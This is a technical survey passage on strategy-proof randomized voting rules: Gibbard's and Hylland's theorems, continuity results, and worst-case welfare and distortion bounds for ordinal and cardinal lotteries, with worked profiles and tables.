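With three candidates, the point-voting probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0 make each candidate's chance of winning proportional to their Borda score. In the three-voter example, A wins with probability 3/9, B with 4/9 and C with 2/9. The supporting-size scheme with bₛ = s/n gives the same lottery, because it is equivalent to drawing a pair of candidates and a voter at random and electing whichever of the pair the voter prefers. Using Borda scores only as odds makes the rule truthful, whereas the usual Borda count, which elects the candidate with the highest score, is easy to manipulate.

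Gibbard regarded mixtures of unilateral and duple mechanisms as "grossly defective" for making community decisions. According to Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, Barberà was more optimistic and thought many of them were reasonable. They are fairer than a fixed dictatorship, since every voter can have the same influence. But they require a good deal of randomness, as Barberà (1977) showed in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*. If such a mechanism always elects a unanimous favourite and leaves little to chance, it is either manipulable or dictatorial.

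Suppose there are at least three candidates, and that a candidate must have no chance of winning if everyone prefers some other candidate. Gibbard showed that a truthful lottery based on voters' rankings must then be a random dictatorship, in which each voter has a fixed probability of being dictator. Duple mechanisms cannot be part of the mixture, because everyone might prefer a third candidate to the two who can win.

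If we also require that no other lottery be better for everyone, only an ordinary dictatorship remains. If two voters have opposite favourites but both value a third candidate at 0.6, tossing a coin between the favourites gives each voter an expected utility of 0.5, so both would rather have the third candidate for certain.

### Lotteries that use the scores

Giving each candidate a chance of winning proportional to their total score does not make range voting truthful. Ehlers and colleagues prove this for voters who report utilities on any scale they like, and it is also true for scores from 0 to 1. In the three-voter example, sincere ballots give voter 1 an expected utility of (0.7 × 2.3 + 2)/5.3, or about 0.681. If voter 1 raises A's score to 1, this increases to about 0.682. If each ballot's scores had to add up to 1 instead, voters would do best to give everything to their favourite,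 and the result would be the same as under random favourite.

Other lotteries do give voters a reason to report their scores honestly. Ehlers and colleagues give an example with one voter, whose utilities are 1 for the best candidate, θ for the middle one and 0 for the worst. If the voter reports the middle utility as t, the candidates win with these probabilities:

- best: 1/2 − t²/4
- middle: t/2
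- worst: 1/2 − t/2 + t²/4

The voter's expected utility is 1/2 − t²/4 + θt/2, which is highest when the report t equals the true value θ. A false report lowers it by (θ − t)²/4. With many voters, drawing one at random and applying this rule to their ballot gives a truthful cardinal mechanism. Feige and Tennenholtz's quadratic lottery works on the same principle.

Scores can matter when the outcome is a lottery, because two voters with the same ranking may disagree about which lottery is better. Allowing mechanisms to use scores also makes them harder to classify. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) explain in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* that in a truthful ordinal mechanism, swapping two neighbouring candidates in a voter's ranking can change only those two candidates' probabilities of winning, whereas in a cardinal one, changing a single candidate's score could change every candidate's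 probability.

*Strategy-proof Probabilistic Rules for Expected Utility Maximizers* (Barberà, Bogomolnaia and van der Stel, 1998) presents a large class of truthful rules for voters who maximise expected utility. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen also cite work by Xavier Freixas, with examples in which a cardinal voting mechanism gives a Pareto-better result than every ordinal one. Truthful mechanisms can therefore make good use of scores in some elections, although the examples do not show how often.

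### Finitely many ballots

*Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends the theorem about mixtures beyond rankings. If the numbers of candidates, voters and available strategies are all finite, and every voter has a dominant strategy whatever their utilities are, then the game form is a mixture of unilateral and duple ones.

One example is a majority vote, with an odd number of voters, between electing A for certain and tossing a coin between B and C. Each voter does best by voting for the option with the higher expected utility. The three voters in the running example value A at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 and the coin toss at 0.5, so they all vote for A. If they valued A at only 0.1, their rankings of the candidates would be the same, but they would vote for the coin toss.

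This rule is neither unilateral nor duple, but we can turn it into a mixture of duple game forms by tossing the coin before the vote. The voters then choose between A and B or between A and C, without knowing which pair it is. Neither part is truthful on its own, since voter 1 would oppose A if they knew the alternative was B. Gibbard's 1978 theorem therefore allows much more varied mechanisms than the theorem for rankings, even though both describe mixtures of unilateral and duple parts.

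A ballot with whole-number scores from 0 to 10 gives each voter finitely many strategies, so the theorem covers lotteries based on such ballots if every voter always has a dominant strategy. But a mechanism in which voters report their exact utilities needs infinitely many possible ballots. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen stress that Gibbard's proof depends on there being finitely many strategies and does not extend to these mechanisms.

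### Hylland's theorem

In an unpublished 1980 paper, Aanund Hylland identified the truthful mechanisms that satisfy unanimity, the requirement that a candidate who is everyone's favourite must win for certain. In Dutta and colleagues' version of the result, there are at least three candidates, and voters may have any utilities from 0 to 1, provided that exactly one candidate has utility 1 and at least one has utility 0. Under these conditions, a mechanism is truthful and unanimous if and only if it is a random dictatorship. If it also treats all voters alike, it must be random favourite.

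Dutta and colleagues' proof begins with voters 1 and 2, whose favourites are a and b respectively. Suppose voter 2 values a at almost 1. By falsely naming a as their favourite, voter 2 could make a win for certain, so an honest ballot must also give voter 2 an expected utility of almost 1. Almost all the probability must therefore go to a and b. The proof then shows that how a and b share the probability depends only on which voter supports which, and that a third candidate never gets any. It extends this to more voters by induction, treating two of them as one.

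Barberà (2010), in *Strategy-proof social choice*, cites the 2007 journal version of this paper and its two-page correction from 2008. Shasikanta Nandeibam has given another proof of Hylland's theorem. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility*, extend the analysis to rules that choose a lottery over sets of candidates as an interim outcome. They find that random dictatorship is again the only truthful and unanimous rule on one of the two preference domains they study.

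The result is bad for compromise candidates. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but share a second choice. A random dictatorship never elects that second choice, however highly the voters value it. A truthful mechanism can benefit from scores only if it sometimes fails to elect a unanimous favourite. In the one-voter rule above, for example, a voter with θ = 0.7 has a 27% chance of getting their least favourite candidate.

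Unanimity seems hard to give up, but the theorem also assumes that voters can value a second choice arbitrarily close to their first. Dutta and colleagues relax this assumption by letting utilities come only in steps of size η. In their example, two voters have opposite rankings of three candidates. If both value the middle candidate at 0.5 or more, that candidate can win with probability up to η/(1 + η), and the two favourites split the remaining probability equally. With steps of 0.1, the middle candidate has at most a 1 in 11 chance. The full rule is truthful and unanimous, but its advantage over random dictatorship disappears as the steps shrink. Any limit of truthful and unanimous rules as the step size goes to zero is a random dictatorship.

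### Does continuity rule out using scores?

Ehlers and colleagues drop the assumption of unanimity and ask whether a truthful mechanism must ignore scores if small changes in utilities change the lottery only slightly. In their model, utilities are non-negative, have no ties and need not run from 0 to 1. The model may exclude some rankings, but it must allow every list of utilities that fits a ranking it allows.

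They first show that truthfulness alone nearly always makes a voter's choice of zero point and unit irrelevant. The voter's highest attainable expected utility is a convex function of their utilities, and its slopes are the candidates' probabilities. A convex function has a well-defined slope almost everywhere, and wherever it does, changing the zero point or unit cannot change the lottery. If the lottery also varies continuously while the voter's ranking stays the same, this holds everywhere. The lottery may still depend on how close the voter rates the middle candidate to the best one, as it does under the one-voter rule.

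To rule this out as well, Ehlers and colleagues need uniform continuity, which means that for any bound on the change in the lottery, a single limit on the change in utilities works everywhere. Suppose two voters have the same ranking but different middle utilities. Multiplying all their utilities by a tiny number leaves each voter's lottery unchanged but brings the two lists of utilities as close together as we like. Uniform continuity then requires the two lotteries to be the same, so the mechanism can use only rankings.

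This argument requires all of a voter's utilities to approach zero together, which cannot happen under unit-range normalisation because the favourite's utility is always 1. On that scale, the one-voter rule is uniformly continuous and still uses the scores. *Ordinality in Random Allocation* (2025) also describes the condition as strong. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to abandon scores when every ballot runs from 0 to 1.

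### The missing classification

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen wrote in 2014 that characterising all truthful cardinal mechanisms was still an open problem, which they found surprising. Hylland's theorem had covered the unanimous ones, and Ehlers and colleagues later added results on continuity, but neither describes all the mechanisms that sometimes pass over a unanimous favourite. For ordinal mechanisms, Gibbard's theorem reduces the search for the highest approximation ratio to mixtures of known types. Cardinal mechanisms have no similar list, so a limit on their welfare has to be derived directly from the truthfulness inequalities.

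## How much welfare truthful rules can guarantee with many candidates

With two candidates and unit-range utilities, majority voting is truthful and always achieves the best possible welfare. With many candidates, the truthful rules with known worst cases guarantee only a small share of the best possible welfare, and that share shrinks as the number of candidates grows.

Papers on this subject use order notation to describe how the guaranteed ratio shrinks as the number of candidates, m, grows. A quantity is O(f(m)) if it is at most a constant times f(m) for large m, Ω(f(m)) if it is at least a constant times f(m), and Θ(f(m)) if it is both. The notation omits the constants, which can matter more than the exponents even with 1,000 candidates. The results below assume many more voters than candidates. With only a few voters, random favourite guarantees a ratio of at least 1/n, where n is the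 number of voters, because the voter it draws gets a utility of 1 and no candidate's welfare can exceed n.

### Three simple rules

With m candidates, electing one at random gives an expected welfare equal to the average of the candidates' welfares, which is at least 1/m of the best candidate's welfare. It gives little more than that if every voter values the same candidate at 1 and the others at almost 0.

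Random favourite also has a ratio of order 1/m. Suppose the voters' favourites are spread evenly over the m − 1 candidates other than x, and each voter values their favourite at about 1, x at almost 1, and everyone else at almost 0. Then x's welfare is about n and the winner's is about n/(m − 1).

Random majority, which holds a majority vote between two randomly drawn candidates, does much worse. Suppose x, y and z are each the favourite of a third of the voters, and each voter values all other candidates at almost 0 and ranks the other two of these three last. Each of the three then loses a majority vote against any of the remaining m − 3 candidates, so one of them can win only if the rule draws two of them, which has probability 6/(m(m − 1)). Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen give the ratio of random majority as Θ(1/m²), so in the worst case it does far worse than ignoring the ballots and picking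 a candidate at random.

### Mixing a random candidate with a short list

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen improve on 1/m by mixing two truthful rules. Their rule elects a random candidate with probability 3/4. Otherwise, it draws a random voter and elects one of that voter's top √m candidates at random, rounding √m down. The ratio is at least 0.37m^(−3/4).

The proof first reduces the problem to profiles in which every utility is almost 0 or almost 1. The rule uses only rankings, so moving some of a voter's utilities up or down without changing the ranking does not change the lottery. The expected welfare and the best candidate's welfare both change linearly with the size of the move, and a ratio of two linear functions is lowest at one end of the range. Repeating such moves therefore turns any profile into one of this kind that is at least as bad for the rule.

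Say that a voter likes a candidate if the utility is almost 1. Let x be the best candidate, W its welfare, and T the sum of all voters' utilities for all candidates. The random-candidate part of the rule contributes 3T/(4m) to the expected welfare, and T is at least n because every voter likes someone. This is enough in two cases:

- If W is at most 2n/m^(1/4), the ratio is at least (3n/4m) ÷ (2n/m^(1/4)), which is 0.375m^(−3/4).
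- If T is at least ½nm^(1/4), the ratio is again at least 0.375m^(−3/4), because W cannot exceed n.

In all other profiles, more than about 2n/m^(1/4) voters like x, but T is below ½nm^(1/4). A voter who likes x and ranks it outside their top √m must like more than √m candidates. At most about ½n/m^(1/4) voters can be this generous, or T would be too large. At least about 1.5n/m^(1/4) voters therefore have x in their top √m. The rule elects x through one of their ballots with probability at least

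1/4 × 1.5/m^(1/4) × 1/√m = 0.375m^(−3/4)

Allowing for utilities that are only almost 0 or 1 lowers the constant to 0.37.

With m candidates, the rule guarantees at least 0.37m^(−3/4) of the best possible welfare, while electing a random candidate guarantees 1/m. With 1,000 candidates, the rule's guarantee is 0.21%, about twice that of a random choice. With 53 or fewer, it is below 1/m, so the proof does not show that the rule does better than a random choice.

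### Lee's rule and a correction

Lee proposed a different mixture, which uses random favourite with probability 1/2 and otherwise elects a random candidate from a random voter's top m^(1/3). Lee states that the ratio is Ω(m^(−2/3)), and Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen cite this as closing the gap between their own upper and lower bounds.

The order m^(−2/3) is achievable, but not by this rule. Let k = m^(1/3), and divide the candidates other than x into two halves. A share 1/√k of the voters like x and k candidates from the first half, and rank x just below those k. Each remaining voter likes only one candidate, from the second half, and ranks the second half first, then the first half, then x. Support is spread evenly within each half.

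The rule never elects x, whose welfare is n/√k. With probability 1/√k, it draws a voter from the first group and elects a candidate with welfare of about 2n√k/m, which adds about 2n/m to the expected welfare. Otherwise it elects a candidate from the second half, whose welfare is below 2n/m. The expected welfare is therefore below about 4n/m, and its ratio to x's welfare is below about 4√k/m, or 4m^(−5/6). This falls faster than both m^(−2/3) and Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's m^(−3/4). Lee's proof has a misplaced power of m in its last case, and correcting it gives a bound of only Ω(m^(−5/6)).

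Replacing random favourite with a random candidate solves the problem. The new rule keeps the weights of 3/4 and 1/4 from the earlier rule, but the drawn voter's list has k candidates. Let s be the share of voters who like x, so that W = sn.

Suppose all of them have x in their top k. The rule elects x through a ballot with probability at least s/(4k), and the random-candidate part adds at least 3/(4ms) to the ratio. The sum of these two terms is smallest when they are equal, so the ratio is at least 0.86/√(km). Now suppose all of them rank x below their top k. Each of them likes more than k candidates, so T is more than skn, and the random-candidate part alone gives a ratio of at least 0.75k/m. For a given s, if some of them have x in their top k and the others rank it lower, the bound is a weighted average of the bounds for these two cases.

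A longer list makes the first bound worse and the second one better. The two bounds have the same order when k is m^(1/3), where the ratio is at least 0.75m^(−2/3), apart from rounding. The original rule uses a list of √m candidates, which is too long, so it reaches only m^(−3/4).

### A profile that defeats these rules

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen also prove that no ordinal truthful rule can do better than order m^(−2/3). The profile they use is easiest to see with 1,001 candidates, x and 1,000 others.

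- Each of the 1,000 others has one fan, who values that candidate at 1, x at 0 and everyone else at almost 0.
- Another 100 voters each like x and ten of the others, and rank x just below those ten. No two of these voters like the same ten.

Candidate x has a welfare of about 100. Every other candidate has about 2, one from their fan and one from the voter who has them in a group of ten. If x loses, the winner has only about 2% of the best possible welfare.

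Gibbard proved in 1977 that every truthful ordinal rule is a mixture of rules that use a single ballot and rules that allow only two possible winners. Randomly assigning the candidates' and voters' names before applying the rule cannot worsen its ratio, so we can assume the rule treats all candidates alike and all voters alike. When a rule allows only two possible winners, x is then one of them with probability 2/1,001.

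When a rule uses a single ballot, x cannot have a better chance of winning than any candidate ranked above it, because otherwise the voter would gain by swapping the two. The rule has a 1/11 chance of drawing one of the 100 voters who like x. If it does, x has at most a 1/11 chance of winning, because those voters rank ten candidates above it. Even with the small chance that x wins on a fan's ballot, its total chance is below 1%. Therefore no mixture of such rules can guarantee more than about 3% of the best possible welfare.

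The general version of this argument gives an upper bound of 5m^(−2/3) for m ≥ 20. Copying every voter the same number of times extends the bound to larger electorates. The profile works because x's supporters are a small minority and each of them likes several other candidates slightly more, so a single ballot is not enough to identify x as the one candidate they have in common.

The table shows what the bounds mean with 1,000 candidates and many voters.

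| Rule | Bound on the ratio | Share of the best possible welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Random majority | at most 6/(m(m − 1)) | at most 0.0006% |
| Random candidate | at least 1/m | at least 0.1% |
| Random favourite | at least 1/m | at least 0.1% |
| Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's rule | at least 0.37m^(−3/4) | at least 0.21% |
| Lee's rule | from the correct part of the proof | at least 0.23% |
| Random candidate (3/4) and top m^(1/3) (1/4) | at least 0.75m^(−2/3) | at least 0.75% |
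| Any ordinal truthful rule | at most 5m^(−2/3) | at most 5% |

The lower bounds are not exact. For instance, the argument used for the corrected rule also raises the guarantee for Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's rule from 0.21% to 0.49%. The upper bound is still seven times the best guarantee in the table, though both have order m^(−2/3).

### Truthful rules that the bound does not cover

The argument about single ballots also works if the rule uses the ballot's scores, because the voter can swap the two candidates' scores. The upper bound therefore applies to all ordinal truthful rules and all mixed-unilateral rules, including cardinal ones. It does not apply to cardinal rules that combine several voters' scores in ways that no mixture of single-ballot rules can reproduce.

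Lee nevertheless concludes that "it is impossible to find a better voting scheme". Elsewhere, Lee relies on a lemma that every truthful rule is ordinal, but the lemma is missing from the paper and is false. The one-voter rule whose winning probabilities depend on the middle utility is truthful but uses scores. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen are more careful and list the performance of general cardinal rules as their main open question. The only limit they prove for all truthful rules without ties is a ratio of 0.94, which is far from m^(−2/3).

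They prove a stronger limit for all truthful rules, O(log log m / log m), if voters may value several candidates equally. The proof starts from the problem of assigning items to people, where earlier work had shown that no truthful rule can guarantee more than order 1/√n of the best total value for n people. We can turn this into an election by making every possible assignment a candidate. People care only about which item they receive, so they value many candidates equally.

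This construction needs roughly n^(√n + 2) candidates, so nine voters would need 59,049 to obtain a bound of order 1/3. The limit shows that, if ties are possible, a truthful rule cannot keep the ratio above a fixed positive constant as m grows, even if it uses scores. But log log m / log m shrinks so slowly that cardinal rules could still do much better than ordinal ones.

### Truthful rules under unit-sum

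Bhaskar and Ghosh studied the distortion (higher is worse) of truthful cardinal rules with unit-sum utilities. They found that it is Θ(mn) for deterministic rules and at least Ω(m) for unanimous rules. For randomised rules in general, the distortion is at least Ω(√m), and O(√(m log m)) is achievable.

The result for deterministic rules follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that one voter is a dictator if at least three candidates can win. The dictator may value every candidate at about 1/m, while all the other voters value a different candidate at 1 and the dictator's favourite at 0. The winner's welfare is then about 1/m and the best candidate's is about n − 1, so the distortion is about mn. Under unit-range normalisation, the dictator gets a utility of 1 from the winner, so the distortion is only about n.

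The bound for unanimous rules holds under both unit-sum and unit-range. By Hylland's theorem, a truthful and unanimous rule must be a random dictatorship. Every random dictatorship does badly on the same profile as random favourite, in which everyone has the same second choice and the favourites are spread evenly over the other candidates. Each voter values their top two candidates at almost 1/2 under unit-sum and almost 1 under unit-range, so the distortion is about m − 1 in both cases.

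A limit of order √m arises as follows, at least for rules whose lottery depends only on the voters' preferences between lotteries. Ehlers and colleagues showed that truthfulness nearly always requires this property. Suppose that √m candidates are each the favourite of an equal share of the voters, and that every voter is indifferent between all the candidates except their favourite. At least one of these favourites, a, wins with probability 1/√m or less.

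Under unit-sum, such a voter may value their favourite at 1 and the others at 0, or the favourite at slightly more than 1/m and the others at slightly less. Voters of either type care only about their favourite's chance of winning, so they have the same preferences between lotteries. Let a's supporters be of the first type and everyone else of the second. Then a has welfare of at least n/√m, and each other candidate has about n/m. Because a rarely wins, the expected welfare is at most about 2n/m, so the distortion is at least about √m/2.

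This argument depends on some voters barely caring about the outcome, so it fails under unit-range normalisation, which gives both types of voter a utility of 1 for their favourite and 0 for the others. All √m favourites then have the same welfare.

| Truthful rules | Distortion, unit-sum | Distortion, unit-range |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Θ(mn) | Θ(n) |
| Unanimous | at least order m | at least order m |
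| Ordinal | Θ(√(m log m)) | Θ(m^(2/3)) |
| Any randomised rule | at least order √m | at least 1/0.94, or about 1.06 |

### Rules based on a sphere

Bhaskar and Ghosh achieve a distortion of O(√(m log m)) with a class of cardinal rules that they call randomised hyperspherical mechanisms. Ordinal rules can match this distortion, so the mechanisms are interesting mainly because they differ so much from ordinal rules. They violate two of Gibbard's conditions for truthful ordinal rules: non-perversity, under which moving a candidate up a ballot never lowers that candidate's chance of winning, and localisation, under which reordering neighbouring candidates does not affect any other candidate's chance.

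A simple rule based on a sphere shows how this is possible. Treat each lottery over the candidates as a point in space, with the candidates' probabilities as its coordinates. Draw the largest possible sphere around the lottery that gives everyone an equal chance, without letting any probability become negative. The rule then draws a voter and chooses the lottery on the sphere that is best for the utilities they report:

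pⱼ = 1/m + r(uⱼ − ū)/d

Here ū is the average of the reported utilities, d is the square root of the sum of the squared differences from that average, and r is the sphere's radius, 1/√(m(m − 1)). An honest report always gets the voter their best lottery on the sphere, so no voter can gain by lying.

In the three-voter example, voter 1's ballot would give B a 57.7% chance, A 40.8% and C 1.5%. If the voter instead scored A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, C's chance would fall to 0.1%. This violates localisation, because only A and B have swapped places in the voter's ranking. With four candidates, moving a candidate from third place to second can lower their chance if their score also drops from 0.85 to 0.1, which violates non-perversity.

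This simple rule never gives any candidate more than a 2/m chance of winning, so its distortion is at least m/2 when everyone has the same favourite and values no one else. A sphere alone is therefore not enough to produce a good rule for many candidates. But truthful cardinal rules like this one can respond to ballots in ways that ordinal rules cannot, so a limit on ordinal rules does not automatically apply to cardinal ones.

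### Separating the cost of rankings from the cost of truthfulness

A truthful ordinal rule may lose welfare because it ignores the scores or because it must leave voters no reason to lie. Craig Boutilier and colleagues studied only the first loss and showed in 2015 that under unit-sum every ordinal rule has a distortion of Ω(√m), even if it uses lotteries. According to *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Soroush Ebadian and colleagues matched this bound in 2022 with a rule that achieves O(√m).

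Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh (2018), in *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections*, measured how much truthfulness adds to this. For a single winner, their rule elects a random candidate with probability 1/2. Otherwise it picks a voter at random and elects a candidate from that voter's ballot, with probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down the ranking. This second part is the harmonic rule, which Boutilier and colleagues had introduced.

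These probabilities suit unit-sum utilities because a voter's utility for the candidate they rank in position r is at most 1/r. If it were higher, their top r utilities would add up to more than 1. A candidate's harmonic score, the sum of 1/r over all ballots, is therefore at least as large as their welfare. If the best candidate's harmonic score is small, their welfare must be small too, so electing a random candidate loses little welfare. If the score is large, the harmonic part of the rule gives that candidate a good chance of winning.

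To make this precise, let the best candidate's harmonic score be sn, and let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. The harmonic part elects the best candidate with probability s/H. The average welfare of a random candidate is n/m, at least a share 1/(ms) of the best candidate's. Each part of the rule has probability 1/2, so the ratio is at least

½ × (s/H + 1/(ms)) ≥ 1/√(mH)

The distortion is therefore at most √(mH), which is about 87 for 1,000 candidates.

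Bhaskar and colleagues also prove that no truthful ordinal rule can improve on the order √(m log m). For each position r, they construct a profile in which a minority of voters rank the best candidate in position r and value their top r candidates equally. The other voters rank this candidate last and are almost indifferent between all the candidates. A truthful rule can do well on this profile only if it gives position r a probability of order 1/(r log m). It would need to do this for many positions at once, and if its distortion were low enough, the required probabilities would add up to more than 1.

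Truthfulness therefore costs ordinal rules only a factor of order √(log m), and Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that it "comes nearly for free". But this compares one ordinal rule with another. If we start from range voting with sincere ballots, requiring truthfulness is expensive even when the rule may use the full scores:

| Distortion under unit-sum | Voters report honestly by assumption | The rule must be truthful |
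|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 1 | between order √m and order √(m log m) |
| Rankings only | Θ(√m) | Θ(√(m log m)) |

Requiring truthfulness or using only rankings is enough on its own to raise the distortion from 1 to at least order √m, and adding the other restriction makes little further difference. It is hard for a truthful rule to use the information that rankings leave out, so a designer who insists on truthfulness loses little more welfare by asking only for rankings, at least in the worst case under unit-sum.

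If voters are honest, a little information about their scores recovers most of the loss. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) describes a rule that asks each voter for a ranking and O(log² m) of their utilities, and achieves constant distortion without a lottery. Asking for O(log m) utilities is enough for O(√m) distortion. The paper conjectures that O(log m) utilities would be enough for constant distortion, and that a fixed number would be enough for O(√m) distortion.

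Bhaskar and colleagues go further with a rule that gives each voter a random threshold between 0 and 1. The voter approves every candidate they value at least that much. A voter whose utility for a candidate is 0.3 approves that candidate with probability 0.3, so the share of voters who approve a candidate estimates the candidate's average utility. With enough voters, the distortion is close to 1. Even with ten million voters and ten candidates, however, their proof only guarantees a loss of at most about 20%, although the typical error should be much smaller. The rule is not truthful, because voters could ignore their thresholds and approve only the candidates they want to help.

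### Why the normalisation changes the result

The distortion of truthful ordinal rules is on the order of m^(2/3) under unit-range and √(m log m) under unit-sum. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the difference to the voters' total utilities, which can vary widely under unit-range. A voter who likes many candidates contributes more to total welfare than one who likes a single candidate, but giving the first voter more influence does not improve a truthful rule's worst-case distortion.

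In the profile with 1,001 candidates, the utilities of each of the 100 voters who like x add up to about 11, while each fan's add up to about 1. Under unit-sum, each of the 100 voters would value x at 1/11, so x's welfare would fall from 100 to about 9, and every other candidate would have about 1.1. A rule that failed to elect x would then achieve 12% of the best possible welfare instead of 2%.

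With m = 1,000 candidates, the difference in exponents hardly matters, since m^(2/3) is 100 and √(m log m) is about 83. So the claim that truthful rules do better under one normalisation than the other is mainly about how their guarantees scale as m grows. It also compares two different definitions of welfare.

### Exact values for a few candidates

Order notation is a poor guide to most elections, which have far fewer than 1,000 candidates. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* calculates worst-case values under unit-sum for two to five candidates. The best truthful rules in the paper are point-voting schemes.

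| Number of candidates | Best point-voting scheme | Lower bound for any ordinal lottery | Best deterministic positional rule found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 2.09 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 2.47 | 2.30 | 11.4 |

With five candidates, the best point-voting scheme is at most about 7% worse than the best possible ordinal lottery. The loss from requiring truthfulness may be even smaller, because truthful rules also include supporting-size schemes, which are not part of this calculation. A distortion of 2.47 guarantees about 40% of the best possible welfare, which is much more useful than the guarantees for 1,000 candidates.

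Adding the same constant to every harmonic score, which amounts to sometimes electing a random candidate, gives the lowest order of distortion for large m. But with five candidates, the version tested in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* has a distortion of 3.17, compared with 2.68 for the plain harmonic rule.

For two candidates, Bhaskar and colleagues found the best truthful rule for every possible division of the votes. If a share α of the voters prefer candidate a, their "tempered majority" rule elects a with probability

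(2α − α²)/(1 + 2α − 2α²)

This probability rises with α, so voters have no reason to support the candidate they like less. The distortion is 1 + 2α − 2α², which is at most 1.5, compared with 3 for ordinary majority voting in the same setting. But few people would accept the randomized rule, because a candidate with 60% of the vote would win only 57% of the time, and one with 90% would lose about one election in six.

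### What a worst case says about ordinary elections

Tempered majority does not always elect the majority's candidate, because the majority might be almost indifferent while the minority cares a great deal. A worst-case measure gives this possibility full weight however unlikely it is. If voters on both sides usually have similar amounts at stake, the ordinary majority winner is usually the better choice.

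The same problem is more serious with many candidates. Suppose 1,000 candidates are running, and every voter values x at 1 and every other candidate at almost 0. Random favourite always elects x. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's rule has a better worst-case guarantee, but it elects x with a probability of only 0.9%, because it usually picks a random candidate and otherwise chooses from a list of 31.

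Almost any rule does well with some other electorates. If 10,000 voters have independent utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the candidates' average utilities will all be close to 0.5. The best of 1,000 candidates will average about 0.51, so choosing one at random provides about 98% of the best possible welfare. The same rule guarantees only 0.1% in the worst case. We can't predict from either figure how the rule would perform with real voters, whose preferences are neither independent nor chosen to make it fail.

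Measuring distortion on actual ballots, with the worst case taken only over the utilities that fit them, can make the analysis more realistic. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* gives a fast method for finding the lottery with the lowest distortion on a given set of rankings. The method averaged less than ten seconds per set on 7,742 real sets of rankings, but the paper does not report the distortions. Choosing this lottery separately for each election does not guarantee truthfulness, because the lottery depends on all the rankings at once.

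## Three candidates, and whether truthful rules gain from reading scores

With three candidates, the only number a unit-range ballot adds to the ranking is the middle candidate's score. This makes the problem small enough for fairly precise answers. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found a truthful rule that uses this score and guarantees more welfare than any truthful rule based on rankings alone.

The table gives their bounds on the best possible approximation ratio with many voters. Its single-ballot rules are the mixed-unilateral ones, which pick a voter at random and use only that voter's ballot.

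| Truthful rules | Achievable ratio | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, single-ballot | 0.610 | 0.611 |
| All ordinal | 0.616 | 0.641 |
| Single-ballot, may use scores | 0.660 | 0.75 |
| All | 0.660 | 0.94 |

For comparison, random favourite and random majority both have ratios of about 1/2, and electing a random candidate has a ratio of 1/3.

### How much weight to give second choices

An ordinal rule has to give a voter's second choice the same chance of winning whether the voter likes that candidate almost as much as the first choice or hardly at all.

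If the rule uses a single ballot and treats all voters and all candidates alike, it must be a mixture of random favourite, random candidate and a "top two" rule, which elects either of the drawn voter's top two candidates with equal probability. Two electorates show how these rules can fail. In both, A is the best candidate.

- Compromise electorate: 37% of voters value B at 1, A at almost 1 and C at 0. Another 37% value C at 1, A at almost 1 and B at 0. The other 26% value only A.
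- Majority electorate: 67% of voters value only A, 25% only C and 8% only B. A's and C's supporters rank B second, and B's supporters rank C second, but all these second choices are worth almost nothing.

| Rule | Ratio, compromise electorate | Ratio, majority electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Random favourite | 0.534 | 0.773 |
| Top two | 0.685 | 0.456 |
| Random candidate | 0.580 | 0.498 |
| 49% random favourite, 51% top two | 0.611 | 0.611 |

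The mixture in the last row is Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's best ordinal single-ballot rule. It elects the drawn voter's favourite with probability 74% and their second choice with probability 26%. Giving second choices a better chance would help in the compromise electorate but hurt in the majority electorate.

No other mixture does noticeably better. If we average the two columns with weights of 68% and 32%, random favourite and top two both score 0.611, and random candidate scores less. Every mixture therefore averages at most about 0.611, so none can exceed that in both electorates.

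### A game between designer and adversary

This argument treats the problem as a zero-sum game. A designer chooses a mixture of rules, an adversary chooses a profile of utilities, and the designer's payoff is the ratio on that profile. The value of the game is the best ratio that any mixture can guarantee. One can prove an upper limit on this value by finding a weighted set of profiles on which every rule has a low average ratio.

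The game is finite for a fixed number of voters. By Gibbard's theorem, the designer only has to mix a short list of ordinal rules. The adversary needs only profiles in which every middle utility is almost 0 or almost 1, for the same reason as with many candidates, so there are 12 kinds of ballot, two for each of the six rankings. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen used linear programming to solve the game exactly for up to five voters. The best ordinal ratio is 2/3 for two, three or four voters and about 0.647 for five.

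With three voters, one profile shows why the ratio cannot exceed 2/3. One voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. An ordinal rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must give each candidate a 1/3 chance. Suppose the third voter values A at almost 1, and the other two value their second choices at almost 0. A's welfare is then about 2, and B's and C's are about 1 each, so the expected welfare is about 4/3, or 2/3 of the best.

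Three electorates are enough to prove the limit of 0.641 for all ordinal rules:

- Even split: half the voters value A at 1, B at almost 1 and C at 0. The other half value C at 1, B at almost 1 and A at 0.
- 40–20–40: 40% of voters value only A and 40% only C, and all of these rank B second. The remaining 20% value B at 1, A at almost 1 and C at 0.
- 60–40: 60% of voters value only A and 40% only C, and everyone ranks B second.

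| Rule | Even split | 40–20–40 | 60–40 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random favourite | 0.500 | 0.733 | 0.867 | 0.641 |
| Top two | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.433 | 0.641 |
| Random majority | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.667 | 0.641 |
| Random candidate | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.641 |

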